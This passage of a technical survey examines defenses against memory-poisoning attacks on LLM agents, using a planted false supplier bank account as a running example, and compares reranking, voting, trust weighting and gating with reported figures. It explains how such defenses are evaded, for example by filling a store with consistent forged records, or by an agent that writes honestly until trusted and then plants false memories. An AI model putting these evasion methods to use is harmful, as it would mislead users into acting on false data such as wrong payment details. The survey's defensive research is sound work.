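A contradiction check compares a new entry with existing ones, which gives the system some of the outside information that a content scan lacks. In Karunanidhi's experiment, the true answers were already in the store when the false ones arrived. A contradiction check could have found many of the conflicts, but the experiment didn't include one.

Finding a conflict doesn't show which side is right, because a supplier may really have changed its bank account. Of LongMemEval's 500 questions, 78 test whether a system can handle new information that replaces old. Without an attack, Karunanidhi's system answered 94% of these correctly. Always keeping the older entry would make many of these answers wrong, and always accepting the newer text would help the attacker.

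*Uni-Mem* (2026) shows how a check designed for accuracy can favour the newer text. Its agent must search for duplicates, outdated entries and contradictions before writing, and it updates an existing entry if the current messages explicitly correct it. This is sensible when the messages come from an honest user, but it exposes true entries to the same kind of overwriting as the editor in the old Mem0. The search would also find no contradiction for a false statement about a subject that is new to the store.

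Models may not be good at this kind of checking either. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tested such checks on 391 memories that arose without an attack, 78 of which the conversation history contradicted or failed to support. With a Qwen model, checking against a broad stretch of that history kept about 90% of the valid memories but also admitted 81% of the bad ones. Adding another check reduced the share of bad memories admitted to 77%. The simplest version, which looked only at the passages a memory cited, admitted 85%, and the difference could be due to chance. With a Llama model, the most elaborate version admitted more bad memories than the simplest one. A direct contradiction, such as a different account number, may be easier to spot than these errors.

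Torres and colleagues' checklist includes an item on contradictions, but that item accounts for only a tenth of the final score, so their results don't show what a dedicated contradiction check could add. Such a check would probably be most useful for deciding when to ask someone.

### Asking the user

*memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory systems, includes a step where the system shows a person how a proposed entry differs from what is already stored and saves it only if they approve. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* reports a more selective version from the security company Forcepoint, which gives each memory a risk score. The system can then reject a risky memory, quarantine it, mark it as untrusted or ask the user.

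For Tarn Paper, the owner would see the old account number, the new one and the email that the new one came from. They could then phone the supplier to check the new number, which would be more reliable than any comparison of texts.

This protects the owner only if they read what they are approving. In MPBench, the most successful attacks against OpenClaw relied on a routine "yes" from the user. Those users weren't reviewing a proposed memory, so a separate approval screen should work better. But someone who has to approve every small preference will probably stop reading, so the system should ask only about changes that matter, such as new payment details.

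Even a user's direct request to save information may not be evidence that the information is correct. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) distinguishes information that users state in their own words from information that appears only in a document they point to. A user who says "save the payment details from this email" has asked the assistant to keep those details but hasn't confirmed that they are correct.

Approving entries one at a time can also miss harm that no single entry reveals. Gao and colleagues found that existing defenses reduce the harm from entries that are dangerous on their own, but often miss harm that appears only when the system recalls several entries together or when a later request triggers it. For example, one note might say that Tarn Paper now belongs to a larger group, and another might give that group's account number. Each could look routine, and the owner might approve them weeks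 apart, but they would form a false payment instruction when the assistant recalled them together.

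## Can reranking or cross-checking the recalled memories remove the bad ones?

Unlike a check before storage, a check at recall can use the user's question and all the entries that the reader model is about to receive. A developer can score the entries again against the question and drop the lowest-scoring ones, or compare the entries with one another and look for any that don't fit.

### Scoring the entries a second time

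Reranking means fetching more candidates than the system needs, say 50 instead of 10, rescoring them with a second method, and keeping the best 10. The second scorer is often a cross-encoder, a model that processes the question and one entry together. An ordinary encoder embeds each entry before the question is asked, whereas a cross-encoder can match details in the two texts. It might detect that an entry about Tarn Paper concerns a late delivery when the question is about a payment.

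Reranking should remove much of the noise, meaning entries on roughly the right subject that don't help with the question. It should also remove most hubs, because a text that lies near thousands of questions rarely answers any of them. It especially hinders an attacker who plants a vector with unrelated text attached, because the cross-encoder scores the text and ignores the vector.

A fluent false answer is much harder to remove. A reranker trained to favour passages that answer the question might well rank the planted entry about Tarn Paper above the true one, and it would score a false near-copy of a true entry about the same as the original. Fetching 50 candidates can bring back a true entry that planted ones had pushed out of the top ten, but the reranker must then place it among the ten best.

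*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) presents a similar argument as a theorem. If an attacker can always write fluent text that is close to the question and makes a false claim, no fixed rule that accepts or rejects an entry based only on its content and the question can guarantee to keep planted memories out. The proof is loose, since a rule that rejects every entry is a counterexample, but it does apply to a reranker with an ordinary cutoff score.

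### Removing near-duplicates

An attacker may plant several versions of the same false entry to fill the top places. Diversification counters this by penalising entries that resemble ones already chosen. The standard method, maximal marginal relevance, builds the list one entry at a time. At each step it chooses the entry d with the highest value of

λ · sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) · max sim(d, s)

where q is the question, s stands for each entry already on the list, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The first term favours entries near the question, and the second penalises entries near something already chosen. With λ = 1, the method is the same as top-k retrieval.

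Suppose the store contains three versions of the false Tarn Paper entry, all nearer to the question than the true one. Top-3 retrieval would return only those three. With λ = 0.5, diversification first chooses the nearest planted entry and then scores the others as follows, again with invented similarities:

| Remaining entry | Similarity to the question | Similarity to the first choice | Score |
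|---|---|---|---|
| Office heating | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| True: account ending 4417 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.050 |
| Second planted version | 0.81 | 0.95 | −0.070 |
| Third planted version | 0.80 | 0.95 | −0.075 |

The heating note ranks second and the true entry third. The reader model now receives both account numbers, but the false one still comes first and an irrelevant note takes up one of the places.

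Diversification can also remove the true entry. A false twin might have a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the original, so once the search picks one, the other looks like a duplicate. If it picks the false one first, the true entry's score drops to 0.25 − 0.49 = −0.24, well below every score in the table.

### Finding the words that make a text rank highly

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) presents two defenses for document collections. One of them, RAGMask, combines reranking with a test of each text. It fetches extra candidates, hides a few words at a time and recalculates each text's similarity to the question. If hiding certain words lowers the similarity sharply, it deletes them. It then reranks the candidates using the remaining text. The idea is that when an attacker adds words to an irrelevant document to get it recalled, the document's score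 depends heavily on those words.

RAGPart cuts each document into fragments, usually five, and embeds them separately. It averages the embeddings of different combinations of fragments, searches each set of averages, and keeps the documents that come up most often. Words added to one or two fragments have less influence on an average than on an embedding of the whole document.

To test both, Pathmanathan and colleagues altered random irrelevant documents so that the search would recall them for a given question. The table shows their results on Natural Questions, averaged over four encoders.

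| What the search recalled | No defense | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document with the question's wording added | 71% | 1% | 6% |
| A document fluently reworded to fit the question | 80% | 5% | 7% |
| A relevant document, with no attack | 74% | 49% | 61% |

The first two rows are impressive, but the last shows a large loss in normal retrieval. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe both methods as preserving it, yet RAGPart lost a third. The losses were similar on a set of financial questions. Retrieving genuine documents also depends on a few important words, so a method that weakens the influence of those words will sometimes make the right document harder to retrieve.

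The threshold for deleting words controls this trade-off. In one series of tests on the financial questions, a strict threshold cut recall of planted documents from 95% to 7% and recall of relevant ones from 74% to 66%. A more lenient threshold kept recall of relevant documents at 73%, but recall of planted ones was 28%.

These methods may work less well on memory entries than on documents. A note such as "Tarn Paper: pay to account ending 4417" is too short to cut into five useful fragments. Hiding "Tarn Paper" would probably lower the note's similarity to the owner's question the most, but those are the words that make the note relevant.

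Both methods also assume that the planted text would not be relevant without the attacker's changes. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document that names Berlin as the capital of France. It already closely matches a question about France's capital, so there is no added wording for these methods to find, and they argue that a defense at the retrieval stage can't stop it. Ouyang and Hou (2026) add in *Memlineage* that such filters can't tell a harmless summary from one in which the agent restates an attacker's text as its own.

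### Letting the entries vote

Another approach is to have the model answer from each recalled entry separately and then count the answers, as RobustRAG did for document collections in 2024. This limits a planted text to corrupting the answer from its own entry, whereas one forceful text can change how the model treats the other entries when it reads them all together.

Suppose ten recalled memories vote on an answer, with eight for the right answer and two for a wrong one. If an attacker replaces two of the eight with planted memories that vote for the wrong answer, the right answer still wins 6 to 4. Replacing three produces a 5 to 5 tie.

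More generally, let the right answer have a votes and its nearest rival b. Each swap takes one vote from the right answer and gives one to the rival, so after s swaps the right answer wins if

a − s > b + s, which is the same as a − b > 2s

The lead must be greater than twice the number of swapped entries. In the example the lead is 6, so it meets this condition for two swapped entries but not for three.

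This is the worst case for the defender. If the planted memories supported a new answer instead of the existing wrong one, three swaps would leave the right answer ahead 5 to 3, with the other two votes elsewhere. A planted memory also does less damage if it replaces an entry that supported no answer, because the lead then shrinks by one instead of two.

This kind of arithmetic lets a developer make guarantees without knowing what the attacker will write. According to Lin and colleagues, RobustRAG certifies a minimum quality for the answer to a particular question, as long as the number of corrupt passages recalled stays within a set limit. A successor, ReliabilityRAG, identifies which documents contradict each other and, according to Sharma, bases its answer on the largest group without contradictions. If three planted memories agree with each other and contradict the one true entry, the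 largest such group consists of the planted memories.

Pathmanathan and colleagues object that these methods require the search to find many documents that can each answer the question on their own. They also object to the cost of a separate model call for each document. If a question combines facts from two conversations, neither contains the whole answer, so every vote from an uncorrupted conversation may be "I don't know".

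### Comparing how the agent would use each memory

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to agents that act on their memories. It is designed for records that look harmless but mislead the agent in a particular situation. One of the paper's examples is advice to prioritize urgent-looking emails, which sounds sensible but is dangerous when the email is a phishing attempt.

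A model writes out how each recalled memory would apply to the current request. The system reduces each explanation to a chain of entities and relations, then compares the chains. It discards any memory whose chain differs too much from the rest and saves the rejected chain as a "lesson". Before the agent acts, the system compares the agent's plan with past lessons and makes the agent reconsider if one closely matches.

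Wei and colleagues tested this against AgentPoison on an agent that handles health records. The agent recalled four memories at a time, and they tested it with two reader models and two search models, DPR and REALM. Without a defense, the search recalled planted records every time and the attack always succeeded.

| Setup with A-MemGuard | Attack success at retrieval | Attack success on the final task |
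|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 2% | 36% |
| Llama 8B, DPR | 2% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 2% | 13% |
| Llama 8B, REALM | 0% | 6% |

The paper claims to reduce attack success by more than 95%, which matches the retrieval figures, but on the final task the reduction ranged from 64% to 94%. Oddly, attacks succeeded much more often on the task than at retrieval. Some of those successes may be ordinary errors that happened to match the attacker's goal. The percentages are also consistent with a test of only 47 requests, where each request accounts for 2.1 percentage points.

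The defense worked less well in other tests. On a question-answering task, final attack success fell from 28–54% to 18–43%. Against MINJA, the attack that uses only ordinary queries, attack success fell from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and 23% with Llama. When there was no attack, the defense lowered accuracy on health records by about 12 points in one setup and 10 in another, and barely changed it in the other two.

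With Llama and DPR, recalling eight memories instead of two cut final attack success from 42% to 4% and raised normal accuracy from 47% to 66%. *ER-MIA* found no such benefit from recalling more memories, but the systems it tested did not compare them, and planted memories made up a large part of its stores. Wei and colleagues assume that most stored memories are genuine, so each additional one recalled is likely to support the correct answer.

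They also offer evidence that harmful memories stand out. In scenarios from an existing agent-safety dataset, the relations that a model extracted from harmful and harmless records overlapped by less than 1% on average. But the harmful records in that dataset change what the agent does, whereas the two Tarn Paper entries lead to the same chain, in which the supplier has an account and the payment goes there. Only the account number differs.

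An attacker can also try to make forged records the majority. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), which proposes a competing defense, reports that A-MemGuard works against attacks that plant few records but fails when an attacker fills the store with consistent forged reasoning. The lessons could then make matters worse, because the system would reject the genuine reasoning and save it as a mistake to avoid.

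A method that looks for disagreement can't detect planted memories when they outnumber the legitimate ones and agree with each other. *MemShield*, by Deshmukh and Das, therefore checks the metadata of batches of entries, which they argue reveals coordinated attacks.

### Voting over random samples

SMSR (Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval) has two parts. The first is a keyed hash, a short code that a server calculates from a secret key and an entry's text, session and time. Someone without the key can't produce a valid code. At recall, the system ignores any entry whose code is missing or wrong.

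Sharma tested this on 15 invented questions about company policy, such as how much an employee may spend without approval. The codes reduced the success rate of attacks that wrote directly to the database from 93–100% to zero. They did not help against an attacker who added entries through normal use of the system, because the server gives every such entry a valid code.

The second part deals with that attacker. The system

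- fetches m candidates, normally 20;
- draws five of them at random and has the model answer from those five;
- repeats the draw until it has five answers;
- has a second model label each answer as correct, malicious or neither;
- returns an answer with the most common label.

If t of the m candidates are planted, the chance that a draw of k entries contains at least one of them is

c = 1 − C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

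where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries from m. With one planted memory among 20 candidates and draws of five, c is 25%. The attacker needs at least three bad answers out of five. Even if the model believes the planted memory every time it appears, the probability of that is

10c³(1 − c)² + 5c⁴(1 − c) + c⁵ = 10.4%

This is SMSR's certificate, an upper limit on how often the system will return the malicious answer. It doesn't depend on how persuasive or how near to the question the planted text is. Sharma measured attack success over 450 trials for each tested row:

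| Planted memories | Candidates | Certified limit | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 12 | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 13 | 94.5% | 92.7% |
| 1 | 20 | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 20 | 40.2% | not tested |
| 3 | 20 | 68.4% | not tested |

The first three rows come from a store with ten honest entries and the fourth from one with twenty. Doubling the honest entries cut the success of a single planted memory from 37.8% to 8.0%, because each draw was less likely to include it. In a more realistic test with the larger store, the attacker only sent queries and the agent wrote the planted memory itself. Attack success fell from 65.3% without a defense to 5.3% with SMSR.

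The protection weakens quickly as the attacker plants more memories. To keep the limit at or below 10%, the system needs 21 candidates for one planted memory, 39 for two and 57 for three. The certificate holds only if the developer's estimate of t is high enough. Sharma suggests limiting how much each user can write and rejecting near-duplicate memories.

Counting votes by label instead of exact wording makes the attack succeed much less often. When the honest samples lack the answer, the model's "I don't know" responses are worded differently each time, while the planted answer keeps the same wording. Two identical false answers can then outvote three "I don't know" responses. In one run of the 15 scenarios, the attack succeeded in 93% of them when votes were counted by exact wording and in 13% when the same answers were counted by label. The 13% was partly luck, since repeated trials of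 the same setup gave the 37.8% in the table.

But the labels depend on a judge that can recognise a malicious answer. Each test scenario specified a correct answer and a malicious one. An assistant in normal use has neither, and Sharma doesn't explain how the judge would label answers without them. If the judge could tell which account belonged to Tarn Paper, the system wouldn't need a vote. Having the judge only group answers with the same meaning would avoid the problem, but it would then have no way to favour the correct group.

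Sharma also compared SMSR with a simplified version of A-MemGuard that answers once with memory and once without, and uses the memory-free answer if the two differ. Attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time against this baseline and 8.0% of the time against SMSR. But a model without memory can't know a private company's rules, so the baseline avoids the false answer largely by ignoring memory.

### When a fact is stored only once

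Cross-checking relies on most of the recalled entries being honest and on several of them containing the answer. Large document collections often meet these conditions. Many pages will name the capital of France, for example. But the owner of a small company may tell an assistant only once where to pay Tarn Paper, so only one honest entry would contain the answer.

If the assistant recalls ten entries and only one contains an account number, 4417 gets one vote and the other nine entries don't count. One planted memory with a different number ties the vote, and a second gives the attacker's number a majority. In Karunanidhi's experiment, the search recalled three planted exchanges for every question, so a simple vote would have chosen the false answer wherever the genuine evidence was in one or two exchanges.

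SMSR's random draws have a related problem, because they limit a single true entry among 20 candidates as much as a single planted one. Each draw has a one-in-four chance of including the true entry, so it appears in at least three of the five draws only 10.4% of the time. If the model can't answer without that entry, the system will usually return no answer, even without an attack. For the right answer to win about 86% of the time, four of the 20 candidates would have to contain it. If the search were widened to 39 candidates to guard against two planted memories, a fact stored once would appear in at least three draws less than 2% of the time.

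The results look much better in Sharma's own test of normal use, where the model answered 85% of ordinary questions correctly, compared with 90% without the random draws. If the 80 trials were spread evenly over the four configurations, the difference is one question in 20. But with ten entries and draws of five, a fact in a single entry would get a majority only half the time. So the answers in that test must mostly have appeared in several entries, or the model must have found them some other way.

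In ordinary top-k retrieval, honest entries help only if they are near the question, whereas in SMSR any honest candidate, even an irrelevant one, lowers the planted memory's chance of selection. But it lowers the true entry's chance by the same amount. This dilution effect is no stronger with a store of 10,000 entries than with a store of 20 unless the system fetches more candidates.

A vote among recalled memories needs repetition, which memory systems often remove. The original Mem0 added nothing when an equivalent entry already existed, so a fact the owner mentioned five times could still have only one vote. Diversification similarly reduces repetition at recall. Sharma suggests rejecting near-duplicates before storage, which would block many false memories that closely resemble true ones but also repeated mentions of true facts.

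Where facts do accumulate, a vote tends to favour old information. If the owner confirmed the account ending 4417 six times and then reported a change last week, the outdated number would win 6 to 1. Counting only recent entries would favour the attacker instead.

An assistant can still compare entries to tell when it should ask the owner. To choose between two account numbers without asking, it would need more information about each entry than its text and the number of other entries that agree with it.

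## Does it help to rank memories by trust as well as similarity?

A memory system can record the channel through which each entry arrived and give the entry a trust label based on that channel. In the bookkeeping example, something the owner typed would get a higher label than something the assistant read in an email. The label doesn't measure whether the entry is true. But two entries that match the question equally well can have different labels, so the labels might separate a false twin from the original.

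Aegis, the memory software that Karunanidhi tested on LongMemEval, has five trust labels with fixed values: untrusted (0), unknown (0.5), internal (0.7), privileged (0.85) and system (1). The user's conversations count as internal, while web pages, tool output and text from other agents count as untrusted. When someone asks a question, Aegis reranks the candidate memories by a weighted sum of similarity and trust.

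### How much similarity a label can make up for

If s is an entry's similarity to the question and τ is the value of its trust label, the score is

score = wₛ · s + wₜ · τ

where the weights wₛ and wₜ determine how much each part counts. (The full formula has three further terms, for the entry's past usefulness, its age and other details of its origin. The argument below assumes that these are equal for the entries it compares.)

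A trusted entry T ranks above an untrusted entry U if

wₛ · s(T) + wₜ · τ(T) > wₛ · s(U) + wₜ · τ(U)

which is the same as

s(U) − s(T) < wₜ · (τ(T) − τ(U)) / wₛ

The right-hand side is the margin, the largest similarity advantage that the trust label can make up for. (In one place Karunanidhi's text has this backwards, with the untrusted entry winning below the margin, but a figure caption in the same paper has it right.)

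The gap between an internal and an untrusted label is 0.7. Aegis shipped with wₛ = 0.60 and wₜ = 0.15, which gives a margin of 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. The planted exchanges in the experiment had a similarity advantage of 0.32, so the default weights couldn't offset it. Karunanidhi then tried wₛ = 0.45 and wₜ = 0.35, which raises the margin to 0.544.

The planted entry about Tarn Paper happens to have the same advantage over the true one, 0.82 against 0.50. If the planted entry came from an email and the owner typed the other two, the scores are:

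| Entry | Similarity | Label | Score, default weights | Score, raised trust weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted: account ending 9902 | 0.82 | untrusted | 0.492 | 0.369 |
| True: account ending 4417 | 0.50 | internal | 0.405 | 0.470 |
| Unrelated: office heating | 0.40 | internal | 0.345 | 0.425 |

With the default weights, the planted entry still comes first. With the raised trust weight it comes last, below a note about heating.

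That result depends on the true entry being trusted. If the assistant had learned the account number from a genuine Tarn Paper email instead of from the owner, the true entry would score 0.300 with the default weights and 0.225 with the raised one, below the heating note both times. A genuine email that matched the question more closely could still come first with the default weights, but with the raised weight, even one with a similarity of 0.82 would lose to the heating note. At the raised weight, an untrusted entry with a perfect similarity of 1 would score only 0.45, and any internal entry with a similarity above 0.456 would beat it.

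### What the two settings did

Karunanidhi ran both settings on the same 120 questions and the same 360 planted memories as before, with fifteen entries recalled for each question.

| Test | Accuracy | Planted share of recalled entries | Planted memory ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack, no trust weighting | 30.0% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Attack, default weights | 31.7% | 20.0% | 87% |
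| Attack, raised trust weight | 47.5% | 8.8% | 2% |

The default weights improved the score by two questions out of 120, which could easily be chance. Karunanidhi says the default was based on intuition and that a short calculation would have shown it was too weak.

The raised weight helped, but less than the last column might suggest. A planted memory almost never ranked first, yet about 44% of the planted memories still reached the reader model. If they had arrived in complete sets of three, accuracy would have been about 30% on 44% of the questions, as in the undefended test, and 85% on the rest, as in the clean test, or about 61% overall. Actual accuracy was 47.5%, so the planted memories that got through were probably spread over more questions, with one or two doing nearly as much harm as three.

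In this test, only the planted memories had the untrusted label, so the label alone identified them. To remove that advantage, Karunanidhi also labelled harmless text, a further 19% of the store, as untrusted. About 94% of the untrusted text was then harmless. The raised weight still increased accuracy under attack from 31.7% to 70.0%.

The 70% overstates how well the defense works, because the harmless untrusted text came only from exchanges that the questions didn't need. The raised weight removed all of this text from the recalled entries, leaving the reader with fewer distractions and no loss of needed information. Karunanidhi therefore treats the result as an upper limit. Fewer distractions may not explain the whole gain, though, since this text had made up only about one in fifteen recalled entries.

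The last test had no planted memories, but the exchanges containing the answers carried the untrusted label. Without trust weighting, the system answered 103 of the 120 questions correctly. With the raised weight, it answered five (4.2%) correctly, because the search retrieved none of the needed evidence for any question. In 96% of its answers, the reader model responded that it didn't know instead of guessing.

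A real memory store would rarely receive all of its useful information through untrusted channels. But Karunanidhi argues that the loss is proportional, so a system that gets 10% of its evidence through them would lose about 10% of its answers. For an assistant that handles email, that share could be high, because suppliers' account numbers, meeting times and delivery dates mostly arrive in messages from other people.

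### Is there a better weight in between?

Karunanidhi concludes that no trust weight is usable in a score of this form, although the experiment tested only two weights. In the Tarn Paper example, no weight works because the margin must be more than 0.32 to keep the planted entry below the one the owner typed, but less than 0.10 to keep the genuine email (similarity 0.50) above the heating note (0.40).

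A trust weight can work only if honest untrusted entries lead the trusted entries competing for their places by more than the attacker's similarity advantage. When the search returns fifteen entries, an honest one has to beat only the fifteenth-best trusted entry, so its lead may be well above 0.10. A margin of 0.35 might then have kept some of the evidence that a margin of 0.544 removed. But an attacker can phrase a text to match the question, which a supplier writing an ordinary email has no reason to do, and could probably gain more than 0.32 by also tuning the wording against the search.

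Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied similarity by trust instead of adding them. They gave each health document a trust weight, λ, which ran from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research down to 0.40 for users' posts and 0.30 for AI-generated text. This avoids one fault of the sum, because a trusted document with almost no similarity to the question still scores near zero. But the genuine email from Tarn Paper would still rank below the heating note. If the email had a λ of 0.40 and the owner's notes had 0.95, the email would score 0.20 and the heating note 0.38.

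The test was small, with 120 documents, ten of them misleading, and ten questions. Multiplying similarity scores by trust ratings reduced the misleading documents' share of the top five results from 32% to 28% (from 16 of 50 places to 14). For two questions, the number of misleading documents in the top five rose, apparently because the new scores pushed out harmless documents that also had low trust ratings. The share of relevant results rose from 48% to 72%, so trust ratings may improve the general quality of a search more than its security.

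### A limit on untrusted places

Karunanidhi proposes capping the share of recalled entries that can be untrusted, instead of weighting entries by trust. Untrusted entries would compete for a few places, and trusted entries would fill the rest. An attacker couldn't fill more places than the cap allowed, however closely the planted text matched the question. Genuine information from untrusted channels could still be recalled. Karunanidhi had not built such a cap when proposing it, and no one appears to have published a test of it since.

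The size of the cap would matter a great deal. A cap of 20% would not have affected the attack in this experiment, because the three planted memories filled exactly that share. A cap of one place would have removed two of them and left the reader model with the true answer and one false one. That may not be enough, because accuracy was still only 47.5% with the raised trust weight, which let through an average of 1.3 planted memories per question.

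A cap on untrusted entries would prevent crowding out more reliably. If an attacker planted fifteen false entries about Tarn Paper, plain top-15 retrieval might return only those. With a cap of one, the true entry could compete for the other fourteen places, as long as it was labeled as trusted.

The cap would also stop some attacks that depend on combining entries. When Gao and colleagues varied the number of recalled entries, the success of these attacks started to climb most steeply at about two. If the earlier notes about Tarn Paper's supposed new owner and that owner's account number both came from emails, a cap of one would prevent them from being recalled together. It would not block a single email containing the false account number.

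A cap on untrusted entries could make things worse when the true entry is also untrusted. If the genuine number and the false one both arrived by email, only one would be retrieved, and it would be the false one, which scores 0.82 against 0.50. Ordinary top-2 retrieval would have returned both, so the reader model might have detected the conflict. With the cap, it would receive only the false number.

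A cap of three would also exclude some honest evidence. In the test where the evidence was untrusted, it filled about half of the recalled entries when there was no trust weighting, and the cap would keep less than half of that evidence. Many questions need only one entry and could probably still be answered, but those that combine several conversations might not be.

### Limiting the effect of repetition

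The nearest relative of the cap that anyone has tested limits how far untrusted statements can change what the system believes. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, presents a memory called Nous that stores probabilities. For Tarn Paper's account it might hold a 90% probability for 4417 and 10% for 9902. Each new statement comes with a reliability r between 0 and 1, and the system updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. With two possible values, a statement in favour of 9902 multiplies the odds of 9902 against 4417 by

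r / (1 − r)

The odds quadruple at r = 0.8, stay the same at r = 0.5, and fall to a quarter of what they were at r = 0.2.

Singh first had a model estimate reliability from how confident a statement sounded. An attacker could easily exploit this, since false statements in a confident tone scored 0.96 on average. The defense therefore uses the lower of a tone score and a channel score, so that a confident tone can't raise a statement above its channel's limit.

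In a simulation, four trusted statements established the true value, and an attacker then added false ones through a channel with a trust rating of 0.2. The attack never succeeded against the system that took trust into account, even with 50 false statements. A system that believed the latest statement accepted the false value after one, and a system that followed the majority had accepted it by the time there were ten.

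The formula explains this result, because when r is below 0.5, each repetition of the false claim lowers the system's confidence in it. The same happens to a true correction that arrives through a poorly rated channel. In Singh's tests on contradictory statements, sending the corrections through a channel rated 0.3 lowered accuracy from 100% to an average of 54%. If Tarn Paper really changed its bank and emailed the owner about it five times, each email would raise the system's confidence in the old account.

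The protection also seems to depend on the number of possible values, n. By the paper's formula, repeating a claim strengthens the system's belief in it when the channel's reliability is above 1/n. That threshold is 0.5 for two values but about 0.17 for six, so with six account numbers on record, enough repetition could change the system's belief even through a channel rated 0.2. Singh reports that the defense fails only above about 0.55, which fits a simulation with two values. The simulation also gave every channel the right rating, so it didn't test whether an attacker could get a better one.

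In ordinary use, this kind of memory may make little difference. When Singh replaced the belief updating with a rule that kept the latest value, accuracy on part of LoCoMo did not fall. The questions there rarely involve conflicting statements that differ in reliability.

### Filtering by what the question asks for

A ranking weight gives an untrusted entry the same penalty whatever the user asks. *SAFE-Mem* instead determines, before ranking, what kind of information the answer requires and removes entries whose origin can't support that use. The assistant can use an email to answer a question about what the email said, but not to establish what the owner prefers or permits. Removed entries stay in the store for other questions.

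The paper compares this with other defenses on MPBench, a memory-poisoning benchmark, using four language models as the agent. Recall here means how often the assistant could later supply information that a user explicitly asked it to keep.

| Defense | Attack success rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9–49.8% | 71.5–79.5% |
| TMA-NM, a stricter defense based on origin | 0.5–2.7% | 2.0–9.6% |
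| SAFE-Mem | 1.5–6.2% | 83.1–86.3% |

TMA-NM stopped nearly every attack but lost nearly everything the user wanted to keep, much as raising the trust weight did when the evidence was untrusted. SAFE-Mem avoided that loss and had better recall than the undefended system. Some of the improvement may come from supplying more text, since SAFE-Mem gives the reader model up to four facts and four passages, while the other systems compared recalled four facts.

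SAFE-Mem doesn't fully solve the Tarn Paper problem. "Which account do the payments go to?" is a request for a fact, not for a report of what an email said. If the genuine account number had arrived only by email, SAFE-Mem would probably withhold it when answering that question, just as it would withhold the false one. The owner could still ask what Tarn Paper's email said, and would then know that the answer was only as reliable as the email.

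### Trust that an agent earns

All of these methods assign trust by channel or type of source. A system could instead watch how each writer behaves. Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, describes memory software that several agents on one computer can share, with a trust score for each agent. Consistent writes and low error rates raise the score. Contradictions, flagged content and sudden bursts of activity lower it. In the experiments, the score is

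trust = α / (α + β)

where α counts the evidence of good behaviour and β the evidence of bad. Each agent starts with α = 2 and β = 1, for a score of 0.67. If the score drops below 0.3, the system stops the agent from writing or deleting memories.

In simulations of 200 operations per agent, honest agents reached trust scores of about 0.95, while an agent that planted false memories ended at 0.05. A harder case is an agent that behaves well until it has built up trust. One such agent began writing contradictory content after 100 normal operations, and its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249. It would eventually have lost write access.

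An agent could do a lot of damage before its trust score fell below 0.3. If good and bad operations counted equally, an agent with 100 good operations could commit 237 bad ones first. Bhardwaj's system, SuperLocalMemory, must count bad behaviour more heavily, because the score fell below 0.3 within 100 operations, but the reported results don't include how many planted memories were stored before then. In Karunanidhi's experiment, three planted memories per question were enough to do damage. SuperLocalMemory also records the agent's score at the time of each write, so the first false memories from a previously honest agent would carry a high score.

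Scoring agents also works poorly against attacks through outside text. If an honest assistant reads a false account number in an email and saves it, the entry comes from an agent with a good record. An assistant's score could also drop when it correctly reports a supplier's new account number, because the report contradicts the old entry.

Bhardwaj acknowledges that the trust score did not yet affect the order of search results, so these experiments don't test ranking by earned trust. A later version was supposed to let trust influence how quickly the system forgot a memory, but Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) report in *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* that this feature never had any effect. The code ran for every fact without an error message, but it looked for the trust value in a database table that didn't contain it. Another table held the value for 4,340 entries. The default weight in Aegis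 also did nothing, for a different reason, and there was no sign of the failure until its developer measured the effect.

### Trust that fades with age

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* combines trust scores with time decay to defend an agent that answers questions about health records. The attack is a version of MINJA that makes the agent confuse one patient with another.

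The study first measured the attack without the defense. The agent recalled past queries by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, rather than by embeddings. In an otherwise empty store, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B. When the store already held six legitimate memories, two of them about the same patient, success fell to about 7% and 0%. When the agent recalled ten memories instead of three, success rose again to 38% and 27%. These tests covered only one pair of patients, but they show that this kind of attack doesn't need embeddings and that a few legitimate entries on the same subject can be a strong defense.

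The trust scores had much less effect. Before storing an entry, the system gave it a score between 0 and 1, based on a model's judgement of the agent's output and on checks for unsafe code and known attack patterns. The score could also use the dataset's correct answers, which a hospital's agent wouldn't have. At retrieval, the system would lower the scores of older entries, drop any entry whose score had fallen too low, and rank the rest by similarity and trust.

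With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 entries that reached this stage, so there was nothing left to rank. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 entries, 54 of them planted, and gave all 82 a perfect trust score of 1. A retrieval threshold of 0.5 would have removed none of them, and ranking by trust would not have separated the planted entries from the other 28.

Neither run really tested the decay. The study's hypothesis was that planted memories would lose influence as they aged, so the store would gradually recover on its own. But true memories lose trust with age too. If trust halved every 90 days, the owner's March entry about Tarn Paper would drop from 0.7 to 0.35 by June. A false entry that started at only 0.5 and arrived a week before the question would still have 0.47. Decay would help against a planted memory that had been in the store for months, if the owner had confirmed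 the true account number more recently.

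## Can a record of origin limit what a recalled memory may cause?

An email from a supplier is a poor reason to pay a new account, but the assistant may still need to recall it. Using origin labels to rank memories handles this badly, because ranking only changes how likely the email is to reach the reader model. A gate, which is a check that runs just before the assistant acts, can use the same labels to limit what the email may cause. The assistant can still recall the email and report its contents, but the gate doesn't accept it as sufficient grounds for a payment, a changed setting or a transfer of data.

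The gate needs a record of where the account number ending in 9902 came from and a rule for which actions are serious enough to check, but it doesn't have to determine whether the account belongs to Tarn Paper.

### Tracing a note back to its source

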